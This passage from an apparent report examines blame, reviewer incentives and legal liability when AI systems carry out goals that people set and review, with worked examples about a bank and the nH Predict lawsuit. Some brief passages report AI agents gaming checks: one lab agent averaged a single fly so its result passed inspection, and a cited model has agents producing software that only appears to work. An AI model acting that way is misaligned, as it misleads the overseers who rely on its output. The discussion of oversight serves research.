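| Kirchkamp and Strobel | The decision-maker | Felt less responsible | No difference for the outcome |
| Hüholt and Szech | The decision-maker | Delegators felt less responsible | Delegators felt even less responsible |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | The employee or an observer | Not tested | Employee more responsible |

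People who delegated to an AI, shared a decision with one or followed its selfish advice were treated more leniently, or felt less responsible, than people who acted alone. But evaluators punished people more when they ignored an AI's advice. Results are mixed on whether an AI protects people from blame better than another human does. The choice to delegate may explain some of the difference. In the two experiments that lean towards the AI offering better protection, participants chose to delegate and took no further part in the decision. In the lending experiments, where the AI offered worse protection, the employee was still working alongside it when the mistake happened and looked like the person who could have stopped it. No experiment has varied only this choice, so the explanation remains a guess.

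Whether people are judging themselves or someone else explains less. Nyilasy and colleagues asked some participants about their own responsibility and others about an employee called Jo. People assigned themselves 8 to 10 points less responsibility than they assigned Jo, but having an AI teammate raised both figures by a similar amount. However, Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment by Dong and Bocian in which people held AI more responsible for their own misconduct than for other people's.

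None of these experiments measured blame for a goal-setter and a reviewer involved in the same decision. Nyilasy and colleagues leave hierarchies and teams of three or more to future research. In Kentucky, the legislature set the acceptable level of risk and judges reviewed each case, but Albright observed the judges' decisions, not how the public divided blame between the two.

If the separate results carried over to the bank, the manager would be blamed less, as delegators were, and the clerk would be blamed more, as the employees were. But perceived autonomy could also have the opposite effect, as in Nyilasy and colleagues' example of Volkswagen's emissions scandal, where the executives were blamed more than the mechanics, who had acted under pressure from above. People who knew that the manager had set the target and that the clerk could not refuse it might likewise blame the manager.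 Borrowers usually see neither fact, and their loan offer carries the clerk's name.

A clerk who expects to take the blame has a strong reason to check each loan carefully. Whether she can do so depends on how much time she has, what the system shows her and whether anyone listens when she objects.

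## Why the person checking the AI may stop checking

Checking an AI system's work takes effort even when there are no errors to find, and errors become rarer as the system becomes more accurate. A clerk who has just read two hundred sound loan offers may reasonably expect the next one to be sound too. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School built an economic model of this problem, in which an employer must pay more to keep a person checking the AI as the AI becomes more reliable. They called this result the human-AI contracting paradox.

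### The price of a careful check

Suppose the bank cannot see whether the clerk reads an offer before signing it. It learns only later whether the offer was sound, so it pays her a bonus, b, for each sound one. A proper check takes time and effort that she values at c, and it catches a fraction d of errors. The AI system makes an error with probability e.

If she signs without checking, the offer is sound with probability 1 − e, so she expects to earn b(1 − e). If she checks, she also corrects a fraction d of the errors, and expects b(1 − e + d·e) − c. Checking changes her expected payoff by b·d·e − c, so it is worthwhile for her only if the bonus b is at least c/(d·e).

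Suppose, for example, that a check takes effort she values at $2 and catches 80% of errors. The bonus must then be at least $25 if the system errs in 10% of cases, and $250 if it errs in 1%. The bank pays this bonus on nearly every offer, because nearly every offer is sound whether she checks or not. At the 1% error rate, it would pay an average of $249.50 per offer for $2 worth of effort.

The threat of a $250 fine for each missed error would motivate the clerk just as well and cost the bank much less. A clerk who checked would pay the fine on only one offer in 500. But few clerks would accept such a contract, and *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) rules it out by assuming that pay cannot be negative.

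Yin and colleagues treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of a more general one. In their model, the reviewer chooses how much effort to make, not just whether to check, and each extra bit of effort is harder than the last. If she cares only about her average pay and is paid in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the required payment grows at least as fast as 1/e, as it does at the bank. A more elaborate formula, such as a prize for a perfect month, might slow this growth but cannot stop it. The minimum payment under such a formula depends on the logarithm of 1/e, which doubles when the error rate e falls from 10% to 1%.

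These calculations also assume that the clerk knows the error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies workers who misjudge what the AI can do. If the clerk believed the system erred in 1% of cases when it really erred in 10%, a $25 bonus would not persuade her to check.

### What the goal-setter will pay for

The manager has to decide whether review is worth its cost. Suppose each uncaught error causes a total loss of $10,000, mostly to borrowers, and she bears 5% of it. Suppose also that the clerk's bonus comes entirely out of the manager's budget. The table continues this invented example.

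| AI error rate | Average bonus per offer | Loss a check prevents | Manager's share of that loss | Does she pay for checks? | Remaining loss per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $24.50 | $800 | $40 | Yes | $200 |
| 5% | $49.50 | $400 | $20 | No | $500 |
| 1% | $249.50 | $80 | $4 | No | $100 |

Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% more than doubles the loss, because the manager stops paying for review. A manager who bore the whole loss would still pay for review at a 5% error rate, and the remaining loss would be only $100. At 1%, even she would stop, since the bonus would cost more than the $80 it saved. A manager who bears 5% of the loss stops paying for review once the error rate falls below about 7.8%, and one who bears all of it stops below about 1.8%. Between those two rates, checking stops because the manager bears only part of the loss. Below 1.8%, it stops because it is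 hard to pay for effort that nobody can see.

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Bastani and Cachon find that a firm in this position may rationally delay adopting advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes an earlier economic model, from 2020, with a similar result. In that model, workers "fall asleep at the wheel" when an AI makes most of the decisions. An organisation that needs the information those workers would have gathered may do better to leave decisions with them, or to invest less in the AI's reliability, even if the AI predicts better than they do.

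Goal-setters do not always buy too little checking, though. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), firm owners can pay for hidden tests that make it harder for AI agents to get credit for software that only appears to work. If every firm bought more tests, useful production would expand and wages would rise. Each owner would then earn less from the tests than she had expected, so the amount owners choose is not necessarily too low. In the model, owners still appear to divide their budgets badly. If firms moved a little money from AI capacity to verification, useful output would at first stay about the same, but the agents would misdirect less of their work and people would face smaller expected losses.

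### Do reviewers really fall asleep?

In an experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications for mathematical ability. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's account in *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with a high-quality AI became lazy and careless. They made worse decisions than recruiters with a low-quality AI or none.

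Inattention does harm only if an attentive reviewer would have improved on the AI's answer, so the usual lesson that employers should keep reviewers alert may not always hold. Collins's title asks whether it is "better when the human is asleep at the wheel". If the AI judged the applications better than the recruiters did, every recruiter who overruled it was likely to make the result worse, and one who had stopped checking might have done best. Testing this requires comparing the recruiters with the AI working alone, not just with each other.

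Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of several hundred radiologists in which the AI on its own outperformed about three-quarters of them. Yet giving them access to the AI did not change their average performance. The radiologists were paying attention, but they gave the AI's prediction too little weight and did not account for the fact that it often relied on the same information as they did.

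*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI was confident, but still responded too little to its predictions, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. A clerk with the same habits would skim the offers that the system rated as safe and overrule it on a hunch elsewhere.

### Paying people to think for themselves

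In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a change in pay can make people rely less on AI. They asked 180 Americans to classify up to 30 distorted images in five minutes. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves.

Paying participants only for correct answers encourages them to accept the AI's answers without solving the images themselves. If a correct answer earns 6 pence and solving an image takes effort worth 1 penny, a rational participant will accept an AI answer that is up to 17 percentage points less likely to be right than her own. Holstein and colleagues therefore compared this scheme with two others. The static bonus paid 3 pence for any correct answer and 3 more if the participant had solved the image herself. The dynamic bonus also paid 3 pence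 for any correct answer, but added 6 for solving an image only when the AI's confidence was low. Participants could earn at most £1.80 under each scheme.

| Outcome | Accuracy pay only | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where humans outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
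| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI but had much less effect on accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report the changes in overall accuracy as highly significant, but they are about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would ordinarily be well within chance for groups of 60. The 7-point gain on images where humans outperform the AI is more promising, but still modest for groups of this size.

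Some participants also collected the bonus without doing the thinking, by choosing to solve an image and then entering the answer the AI had already shown them. Such matching answers were much more common under the static bonus (45%) than under accuracy pay (17%), with the dynamic bonus in between (32%). Some of these matches must reflect honest agreement, but several participants wrote that they had made no real effort and only wanted the money. A bank that paid its clerk for each "independent review" might likewise get more completed forms without any closer checking.

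The experiment does not test the contracting paradox itself. The researchers deliberately included many images on which humans did better than the AI, so no participant had to stay alert through hundreds of correct answers to find a wrong one.

Skill also affects the decision to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over unchecked. In the paper's default example, she succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and her employer has more at stake in each task than she does. If she is poor at spotting the AI's errors, the paper's formulas imply that she will do the task herself when it takes her 1.3 units of effort, but hand it over unchecked when it takes 1.5. The switch hardly changes her own welfare, but it reduces the employer's payoff by about 30%. A colleague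 who needed the same effort to do the task but was much better at finding errors would check the AI's work and succeed about 81% of the time.

A small change in workload could therefore lead rational workers to go from working carefully to not checking at all. Huang and colleagues also find that a better AI can make this worse, because some workers then delegate tasks they would otherwise have done well themselves.

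### Audits and planted errors

Yin and colleagues show that the bank can't avoid the paradox by inspecting a random sample of the clerk's work and paying her only for the sound offers in it. An offer she signed unread will still almost always pass inspection. If the bank inspects one offer in ten, the bonus on an inspected offer has to be ten times as large, or $2,500 at a 1% error rate. Comparing her answers with another clerk's also fails, because two clerks who both sign whatever the system drafts will nearly always agree.

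They propose planting errors instead. The bank would add errors to a small share of the drafts before the clerk saw them and pay her for each planted error she corrected. If 5% of drafts contained one, checking would raise her expected pay by 0.05 × 0.8 × b, so a bonus b of $50 would be enough however rarely the AI made mistakes. The bank would pay the bonus on 4% of drafts, or $2 per draft on average, the same as the cost of her effort. At that price, the manager who bears 5% of the loss would keep paying for review until the error rate fell to about 0.5%, though the cost of preparing the planted errors would raise that figure somewhat.

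The theorem covers only pay that depends on whether the final output is right, so it also doesn't apply to a bounty for each real error found. In the bank example, the bounty would also cost $2 per offer on average. But at a 1% error rate, the clerk would earn $250 on one offer in 125 and nothing on the rest, and her income would become less predictable as the AI improved. Someone would also have to confirm that each error she reported was real. Planted errors give her smaller, more frequent rewards, and the bank already knows the right answers.

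Planted errors work only if the clerk cannot recognise them without checking. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing artificial errors with real ones that the AI made and people later corrected. Even then, she would be practising on known kinds of mistake and might miss a new kind. The bank would also need to stop any planted error she missed from reaching a borrower.

The evidence so far comes from simulations. Yin and colleagues applied their method to data from an election survey and a protein study. They calculated that it would cut the cost of reaching a given level of statistical precision by roughly 80% for the survey and 70% for the protein study, partly by choosing more carefully which items people label. The calculations assumed a formula for how reviewers respond to pay, and no reviewers took part.

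Another approach is to make errors easier to predict. The Wharton initiative recommends AI that is reliably strong at some tasks and reliably weak at others. Suppose the bank's system errs in 1% of cases, and all of its errors involve self-employed applicants, who are a tenth of the total. Its error rate for them is then 10%. The bank can pay the clerk $25 for each sound offer to a self-employed applicant and let the other offers through unread, at an average cost of about $2.45 per offer the system makes. That is less than the $4 that review is worth to the manager, so she would pay for it. Cachon describes knowing when to trust the AI as a skill in its own right, and adds that anything that makes inspection quicker or easier will improve results.

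### What overseers of AI agents do

A loan offer is short, and the clerk can check it against a payslip. AI agents carry out long tasks in many steps, which leaves much more to examine. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary lab work. It divides oversight into steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it works and auditing it afterwards.

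Auditing an AI's answer can take far longer than reading it. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a team of five AI agents, was asked which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages. Finding out how they reached their one-line answer would have meant reading a 7,230-word log, which takes about half an hour. In the bank example, a longer audit like this raises c, and therefore the bonus needed to justify a check.

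Checking only the answer may also miss the error. In one laboratory task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the accepted range and the agent would have passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked. A reviewer whose bonus depended on a correct output would have earned it without noticing the shortcut.

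Good tools can make an agent's work much easier to check. Ryo, the laboratory's lead researcher on the project, plots the positions of a fly's left and right front legs before trusting an agent's analysis of its walk. One line should rise as the other falls, and he can see at a glance if it doesn't. But the plot can miss subtler mistakes. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them may shift every label by one video frame. The lines still look right, although each label now describes the wrong moment.

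Passi and Singh conclude that reviewers can intervene usefully only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Developers often provide a pause button or an approval prompt instead, because these are easier to build than a readable account of the agent's work. A reviewer with only a button may become a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for failures she had little power to prevent. A legal duty to keep a human in the loop does not by itself give her the information or control she lacks.

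### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Reviewers may also have reasons to keep quiet about errors they do find. This is the central allegation about nH Predict, a tool that uses records of about six million patients to estimate how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The tool belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. Patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth in Minnesota over the tool's use in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the government's health insurance for older people.

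The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. If the allegations are right, the company set the goal, nH Predict was the executor, care coordinators and doctors were the reviewers, and patients bore the loss.

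Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Potter's source is the news site STAT, which obtained the documents. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. A coordinator had almost no room to disagree with the projection if the target applied to each patient. If it applied to an average, she could lengthen one patient's stay only by shortening another's.

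A target like this does more damage than a missing bonus. In the contracting paradox, the clerk gains too little from finding an error, whereas a coordinator under the reported target would lose by correcting one. More skill or time would therefore not lead her to help the patient. Planted errors would not help either, unless the company also let her act on the real ones.

According to Potter, the widely quoted "90% error rate" for nH Predict is the complaint's figure for the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. It therefore does not measure how often nH Predict is wrong. Out of 100,000 denials, there would be about 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 denials were mistaken. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high an estimate for all denials, but some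 of them may have been too ill to try.

High reversal rates are also common elsewhere in Medicare Advantage. According to Potter, insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of these denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. The rarity of appeals matters more for incentives than the reversal rate, because an insurer that reverses 180 denials in 100,000 pays for very few of its mistakes.

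UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) records the company's argument that the plaintiffs' requests for information rest on a "faulty premise". Federal law blocked several of the original claims, but the court let two go forward, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on the company's coverage documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that the staff and physicians did not really make those decisions.

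The order, issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over records directly relevant to this point, including performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records, going back to November 2017, for the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about care after hospital. The company must also produce its projected savings on such care and documents from the internal board that oversaw its use of AI, but not the tool's source code. The court cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing does not distinguish the algorithm's effect from that of naviHealth's staff and targets. The order covers only the release of documents and does not decide whether the allegations are true.

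Potter reports that Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action. A complaint against Cigna over a different system alleges that its doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second, which would leave no time for review.

In the UnitedHealth case, the plaintiffs asked the court in August to reject a new defence based on the rates the company had filed with regulators, because UnitedHealth had raised it more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition*, 2026). In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota had given the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask permission to sue on behalf of all affected patients (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). The court expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

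## Making goal-setters pay through liability and insurance

The patients suing UnitedHealth want the company to pay for care it refused to cover. Liability compensates people who have already suffered a loss, and the prospect of it can change the goal the next company sets. In the gain-share model, making a bank pay for its borrowers' losses raises its loss share towards its gain share, which reduces its reason to take too much risk.

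### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, whoever caused a harm must pay for it, however careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that American courts usually apply strict liability to defective products, though their test for a faulty design can resemble negligence. Courts generally apply negligence to services. AI agents have features of both products and services. Gabison and Xian suggest that negligence may suit agents better as they become more autonomous, because their work then looks more like a professional service. They also cite scholars who favour strict liability because AI systems are opaque.

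The earlier choice between a careful and an aggressive goal shows how the two rules differ. The careful goal always yields 4, while the aggressive one yields 10 nine times out of ten and otherwise causes a loss of 100. The goal-setter is now an owner, not a salaried manager, and she keeps the whole gain and can pay any damages. Without liability, the aggressive goal is worth 9 to her on average, so she prefers it to a sure 4. Under strict liability, she also pays for the loss, which averages 10. The aggressive goal is then worth −1 on average, so she chooses the careful one.

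A negligence rule has the same effect if the court recognises that the aggressive goal was careless. The classic American test, named after the judge Learned Hand, weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents. The careful goal costs the owner 5 in lost gains and prevents an expected loss of 10, so she is negligent if she doesn't choose it. But courts rarely have such numbers. In practice, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), they compare the defendant's behaviour with the best practice in the industry. If most banks approve 70 per cent of applicants, a 70 per cent target may look reasonable, and the owner would pay nothing.

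But strict liability can make a firm too cautious. Borrowers also gain from good loans, so a bank that pays for every loss may bear a larger share of the losses than of the gains. In the smooth version of the gain-share model, setting the loss share at twice the gain share lowered the net value from 18 to 16. A well-judged negligence standard avoids this excess caution, because a bank that meets the standard pays nothing.

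Neither rule works if too few losses lead to a payment. If only half of the losses the owner caused led to a successful claim, she would expect to pay 5 instead of 10, and the aggressive goal would be worth 4, the same as the careful one. If fewer than half did, she would choose the aggressive goal. In consumer lending, the share is often below half because so few borrowers sue.

### Whether the developer or the operator should pay

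A bank whose AI system makes bad loans can blame the company that built the system. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) use a model to study whether the developer or the user of an AI system should pay for the harm it causes. The user, called the operator, is a professional such as a doctor deciding whether to perform surgery. She can choose a safe option worth nothing to her or a risky one worth V. If conditions turn out bad, the risky option causes someone else a harm of H, which is larger than V, and the operator loses d, which represents the damage to her reputation and her concern for the victim.

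An AI system tells the operator whether conditions are good. The system's reliability is the probability that it has sound information and gives the right answer. The rest of the time it hallucinates, and its answer is no better than a coin toss. The operator can pay k to check the answer, and a check exposes a hallucination with probability m.

In one of the paper's illustrations, V is 4, H is 20, d is 4, k is 0.2, m is 80%, and conditions are bad 30% of the time. If an AI that is 50% reliable recommends the risky option, there is still a 12.5% chance that conditions are bad. An operator who is liable for the harm expects 4 − 0.125 × 24 = 1 from going ahead without checking and about 1.87 from checking first, so she checks. If the developer is liable instead, the operator risks only her reputation. She then expects 4 − 0.125 × 4 = 3.5 from going ahead without checking, more than she could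 get by checking. Skipping the check raises the victim's expected loss from 0.5 to 2.5.

A different drawback of operator liability is that a developer who is not liable spends nothing on making its system reliable, because operators cannot see that spending and so will not pay extra for it. A liable developer does spend money on reliability, to avoid paying damages. The table applies the paper's formulas, including its assumed cost of improving reliability, to three starting points. Total value is what remains after subtracting all harm and costs.

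| Starting reliability | Who is liable | Does the operator check? | Final reliability | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Operator | Yes | 50% | 1.12 |
| 50% | Developer | No | 63% | 0.99 |
| 80% | Operator | Yes | 80% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | No | 89% | 2.19 |
| 90% | Operator | No | 90% | 2.36 |
| 90% | Developer | No | 98% | 2.60 |

The better liability rule can change as the AI improves. With these values, the operator's checks are worth more than the developer's improvements when the AI is 50% reliable. Developer liability becomes the better rule at about 65%, even though a liable operator would still check the AI. Above about 89%, a liable operator stops checking, and operator liability no longer has an advantage. These percentages depend on the chosen values, but De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that, for high-risk activities, operator liability can be the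 better rule only if it induces the operator to monitor the AI.

The two incentives affect each other. If operators become better at finding errors, a liable developer may spend less on reliability, because it expects them to catch more of its mistakes. Developer liability can also make an operator who cares a lot about her reputation avoid the AI altogether, because she knows she would not bother to check it and a failure would still damage her reputation.

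De Chiara and colleagues also consider a conditional rule, under which the operator is liable unless she checked the AI's answer, in which case the developer is liable. This gives her a strong reason to check, but a court must be able to verify that she did. She may also check only to shift the liability. In low-risk activities, such wasteful checking is more likely when her checks are poor at finding errors, because a check that finds nothing lets her go ahead with the developer liable. A bank under such a rule would want a clerk to sign off on every loan, even if the clerk had no time to read it.

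Another option is to split the damages, which gives both parties some incentive but neither the full incentive. The conflict disappears if operators can observe a system's reliability, perhaps through independent tests. They would then pay more for a more reliable system, and operator liability would lead to efficient checking and investment.

In this model, one person decides how much risk to take, checks the AI and pays for the harm. At the bank, the manager sets the target, the clerk checks the offers and the bank pays. Operator liability would give the bank a reason to control both the manager and the clerk, but it would not automatically change the manager's bonus. The model also assumes that whoever is liable can pay in full.

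### Owners who cannot pay

Suppose the owner in the earlier example has assets of only 40. If the aggressive goal fails, she owes 100 but can pay only 40. The goal is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 to her, compared with 4 for the careful goal. She chooses the aggressive goal even under full strict liability, and if it fails, her victims are left 60 short.

An owner is judgment-proof if she has too few assets to pay for the harm she may cause. The owner in this example would need assets of more than 50 to prefer the careful goal, because at 50 the aggressive goal is worth 9 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 to her, the same as the careful one. She would need far more if the loss were rarer and larger. If the aggressive goal instead lost 1,090 once in a hundred tries, she would need more than 590.

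Trout points out that even a company with considerable assets can be judgment-proof against a large enough catastrophe. Trout also reviews studies of environmental damage, which have found strong evidence that firms respond to this limit. However, a firm facing bankruptcy may spend freely on safety, because the money would otherwise go to its victims. This effect matters little for very unlikely disasters.

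### Insurance and the choice of goal

Compulsory insurance can ensure that victims receive the full 100. Its effect on the owner's choice of goal depends on how the insurer sets the premium. If she pays the same amount whichever goal she chooses, the premium cannot influence her choice.

Suppose an insurer covers many owners like her, half of whom have chosen the aggressive goal and half the careful one. The insurer expects to pay 10 for each aggressive owner and nothing for each careful one, so it breaks even by charging everyone 5. The aggressive goal is then worth 4 to its owner, and the careful goal is worth −1. Careful owners will switch goals or leave the business, so the insurer has to raise the premium to 10. Neither goal is profitable at that premium.

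A premium tied to the goal avoids this. If the insurer charges 10 for the aggressive goal and nothing for the careful one, the aggressive goal is worth −1 to the owner and the careful goal is worth 4. She could never have paid for the loss herself, but the premium replaces a rare bill of 100 with a certain one of 10, which she can afford, so she chooses the careful goal. The insurer doesn't have to price the risk exactly, since any difference greater than 5 is enough. It also doesn't always have to find out which goal she has chosen. If it charges these premiums when it finds out and the same premium for both goals when it doesn't, it has to find out more than half the time.

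She would not buy this policy voluntarily, because the aggressive goal is worth 5 to her without insurance and she can get at most 4 with insurance. For this reason, Trout argues that the law should require judgment-proof firms to insure. A deductible, the part of a loss that the insured person pays, would not solve the problem on its own, because it would have to be more than 50 and she has only 40. The law could instead require every owner to hold assets of at least 50. Trout reports that economic theory tends to favour asset requirements where owners mainly control how likely an accident is, and insurance where they mainly control how bad it is.

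Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in such insurance, but Trout's review covers failures as well as successes. American car insurers funded a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on what the inspectors find. But some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hid damaging information, and some employment insurers have coached companies to avoid discrimination lawsuits more than discrimination itself. The US fund for oil-spill victims gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, which works much like a flat premium, and Trout expects such funds to do the least to encourage care.

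Insurers have the strongest reasons to reduce harm when they cover a few large companies against catastrophes. They cannot afford to wait for claims to reveal the risk, and inspecting a few companies costs less than inspecting thousands. Trout also finds that specialised insurers are better at this, especially mutuals, which are owned by the companies they insure. Competition can discourage safety work, because after one insurer makes a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price.

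An insurer's incentives also depend on the liability rule. Under negligence, an insurer can keep claims down by helping its customers meet the industry's existing standard. If it covers the whole industry, it may oppose safety research that would raise that standard. Under strict liability, it has to pay for harm even when its customers meet the standard, so it saves money only by preventing harm or contesting claims.

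Trout opposes a broad mandate that would require many AI developers and deployers to carry modest cover of around $100 million. Insurers competing for customers would probably set premiums too low and wait to see how many claims arrived. The largest AI companies could avoid outside scrutiny by insuring themselves through subsidiaries. Trout prefers a narrow mandate for a few major developers, which would cover only catastrophes, rule out that kind of self-insurance and encourage the creation of a specialised insurer.

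The narrow mandate would do little for the bank's borrowers, who are its own customers and whose losses are small and frequent. Trout sees the least scope for insurers to improve safety in such cases, partly because companies already have commercial reasons to look after customers. That argument is weaker when borrowers cannot tell that a loan is unsafe. Liability insurance covers accidents but not deliberate wrongdoing, so if a manager wanted her system to overstate incomes, the victims could have no insurer to pay them.

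Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, reports that new AI liability policies offer tens of millions in cover, while general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026. Bauer models a professional firm that promises to compensate clients if an AI error gets past its staff. This promise costs less for a firm whose staff are still good at catching errors, so clients can use it to tell which firms have kept that skill.

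In Bauer's model, extra insurance makes this signal more useful only if the insurer's audits can reveal the firm's true skill. The range of jobs for which one promise can separate skilled firms from unskilled ones depends on W + (1 + λ)qK, where W is the firm's own capital, K is the insurer's, λ is the insurer's markup and q is the probability that an audit reveals the firm's skill. With W at 1 million, K at 10 million and no markup, the formula gives 1 million if the insurer never audits and 6 million if its audits succeed half the time. When an insurer that never audits charges a whole profession the same price, skilled firms also subsidise unskilled ones. In Bauer's example, a skilled firm keeps 49% of the benefit from its promise in that case and 97% under full auditing.

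The bank has to put its AI system's goal in writing, so an insurer would find that goal easier to audit than what a manager had told forty loan officers in meetings. The insurer could ask for the approval target and the predicted default rate, and raise the premium when the bank changed either.

### Bonds and companies run by AI

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) study AI agents that act inside a person's online accounts, for example to make bookings or payments. They suggest that providers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond (money set aside in advance to pay for harm) before they can be certified. This is a policy suggestion, not a result of their economic model.

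If the owner paid for a bond out of her 40, she could not spend or hide the money before a claim arrived, but she would have no more to lose than before. A compulsory bond of 50 would prevent the bad choice by keeping her out of the business, since she has only 40. If another company posted the bond, it would have the same reason as an insurer to ask which goal she had chosen.

Zhang and Xu also propose a division of responsibility. Providers would be responsible for unsafe agents under their control and for agents that exceed their instructions. Users would be responsible for fraudulent instructions, unlawful uses and warnings they knowingly overrode. Neither list explicitly covers lawful but reckless goals, so it is unclear who would pay for losses caused by a bank manager's approval target.

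*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes giving AI agents themselves a reason to avoid causing harm, through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that humans would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, and its owners would be on record, so that a court could trace any action to a human. An A-corp that caused harm would pay damages from its own assets, leaving its AI managers with less money and computing power for their goals. Arbel and colleagues argue that capable agents would therefore take precautions against causing harm, whether or not they were conscious or cared about the law.

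An AI executor could then lose money, but only as much as the A-corp owned. An A-corp with assets of 40 that tried to maximise its profits would choose the aggressive goal, just as the owner did. If the A-corp pursued something other than profit, the effect of a fine would depend on how much it needed the money.

A-corps could worsen the human owner's incentives. Arbel and colleagues want them to protect people's other property when an AI misuses what it has been given. Ordinary shareholders have a similar protection, limited liability, so they can lose only what they put into the company. Suppose a wealthy owner puts 10 into an A-corp and has the same protection. The aggressive goal is worth 9 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 to her, twice as much as the careful goal, which she would have chosen if her whole fortune were at stake.

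The usual defence of limited liability is that it lets people invest in risky businesses without having to watch the managers constantly. Lenders to a limited-liability company can charge more interest or demand guarantees, but a stranger it injures has no chance to bargain. For this reason, the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued in 1991 that shareholders should have unlimited liability, in proportion to their holdings, for the harm their companies do to outsiders.

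Arbel and colleagues suggest that an A-corp's owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have averted. An owner who picked the aggressive goal herself could easily have averted the harm. One who left the choice to the AI might argue that she could not. If that argument succeeded, the rule would reward her for staying out of the decision. A court could prevent this by treating her failure to set limits as a failure to avert the harm.

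### Control and the law of agency

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, can create the same temptation to give up control. Gabison and Xian explain that American employers are liable for harm that employees cause within the scope of their work, but generally not for harm caused by independent contractors. Courts distinguish the two by looking at the contract and how much control the employer had. Kolt (2025) quotes a warning in *Governing AI Agents* that under such a rule, operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". A bank that gave its system only an approval target could then be safer from lawsuits than one that also supervised how the system reached it.

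Kolt looks for principles in agency law that are worth borrowing for AI, without proposing to apply that law directly. One is that employers are liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising the people who act for them. A similar rule for AI would remove the reward for giving up control, because a bank that never examined its system's loans would be liable for that neglect. Agency law limits this liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that the limit suits AI agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. The limit would not help the bank much, since more defaults are a foreseeable result of lower lending standards.

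Applying the law's standard of care to AI systems could discourage large developers from building specialised ones. Agents with special skills must meet a higher standard, so an AI system built for lending would have to perform better than a general one doing the same job. Kolt warns that large developers might leave specialised systems to companies with fewer resources, whose products might be less safe. Those companies would also be more likely to be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay damages.

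Kolt suggests dividing liability among developers, deployers and users by asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. The bank manager could easily have chosen a lower target, but she cannot compensate thousands of borrowers. The bank can, and it can also control her, so it is the more likely defendant.

### The law in December 2026

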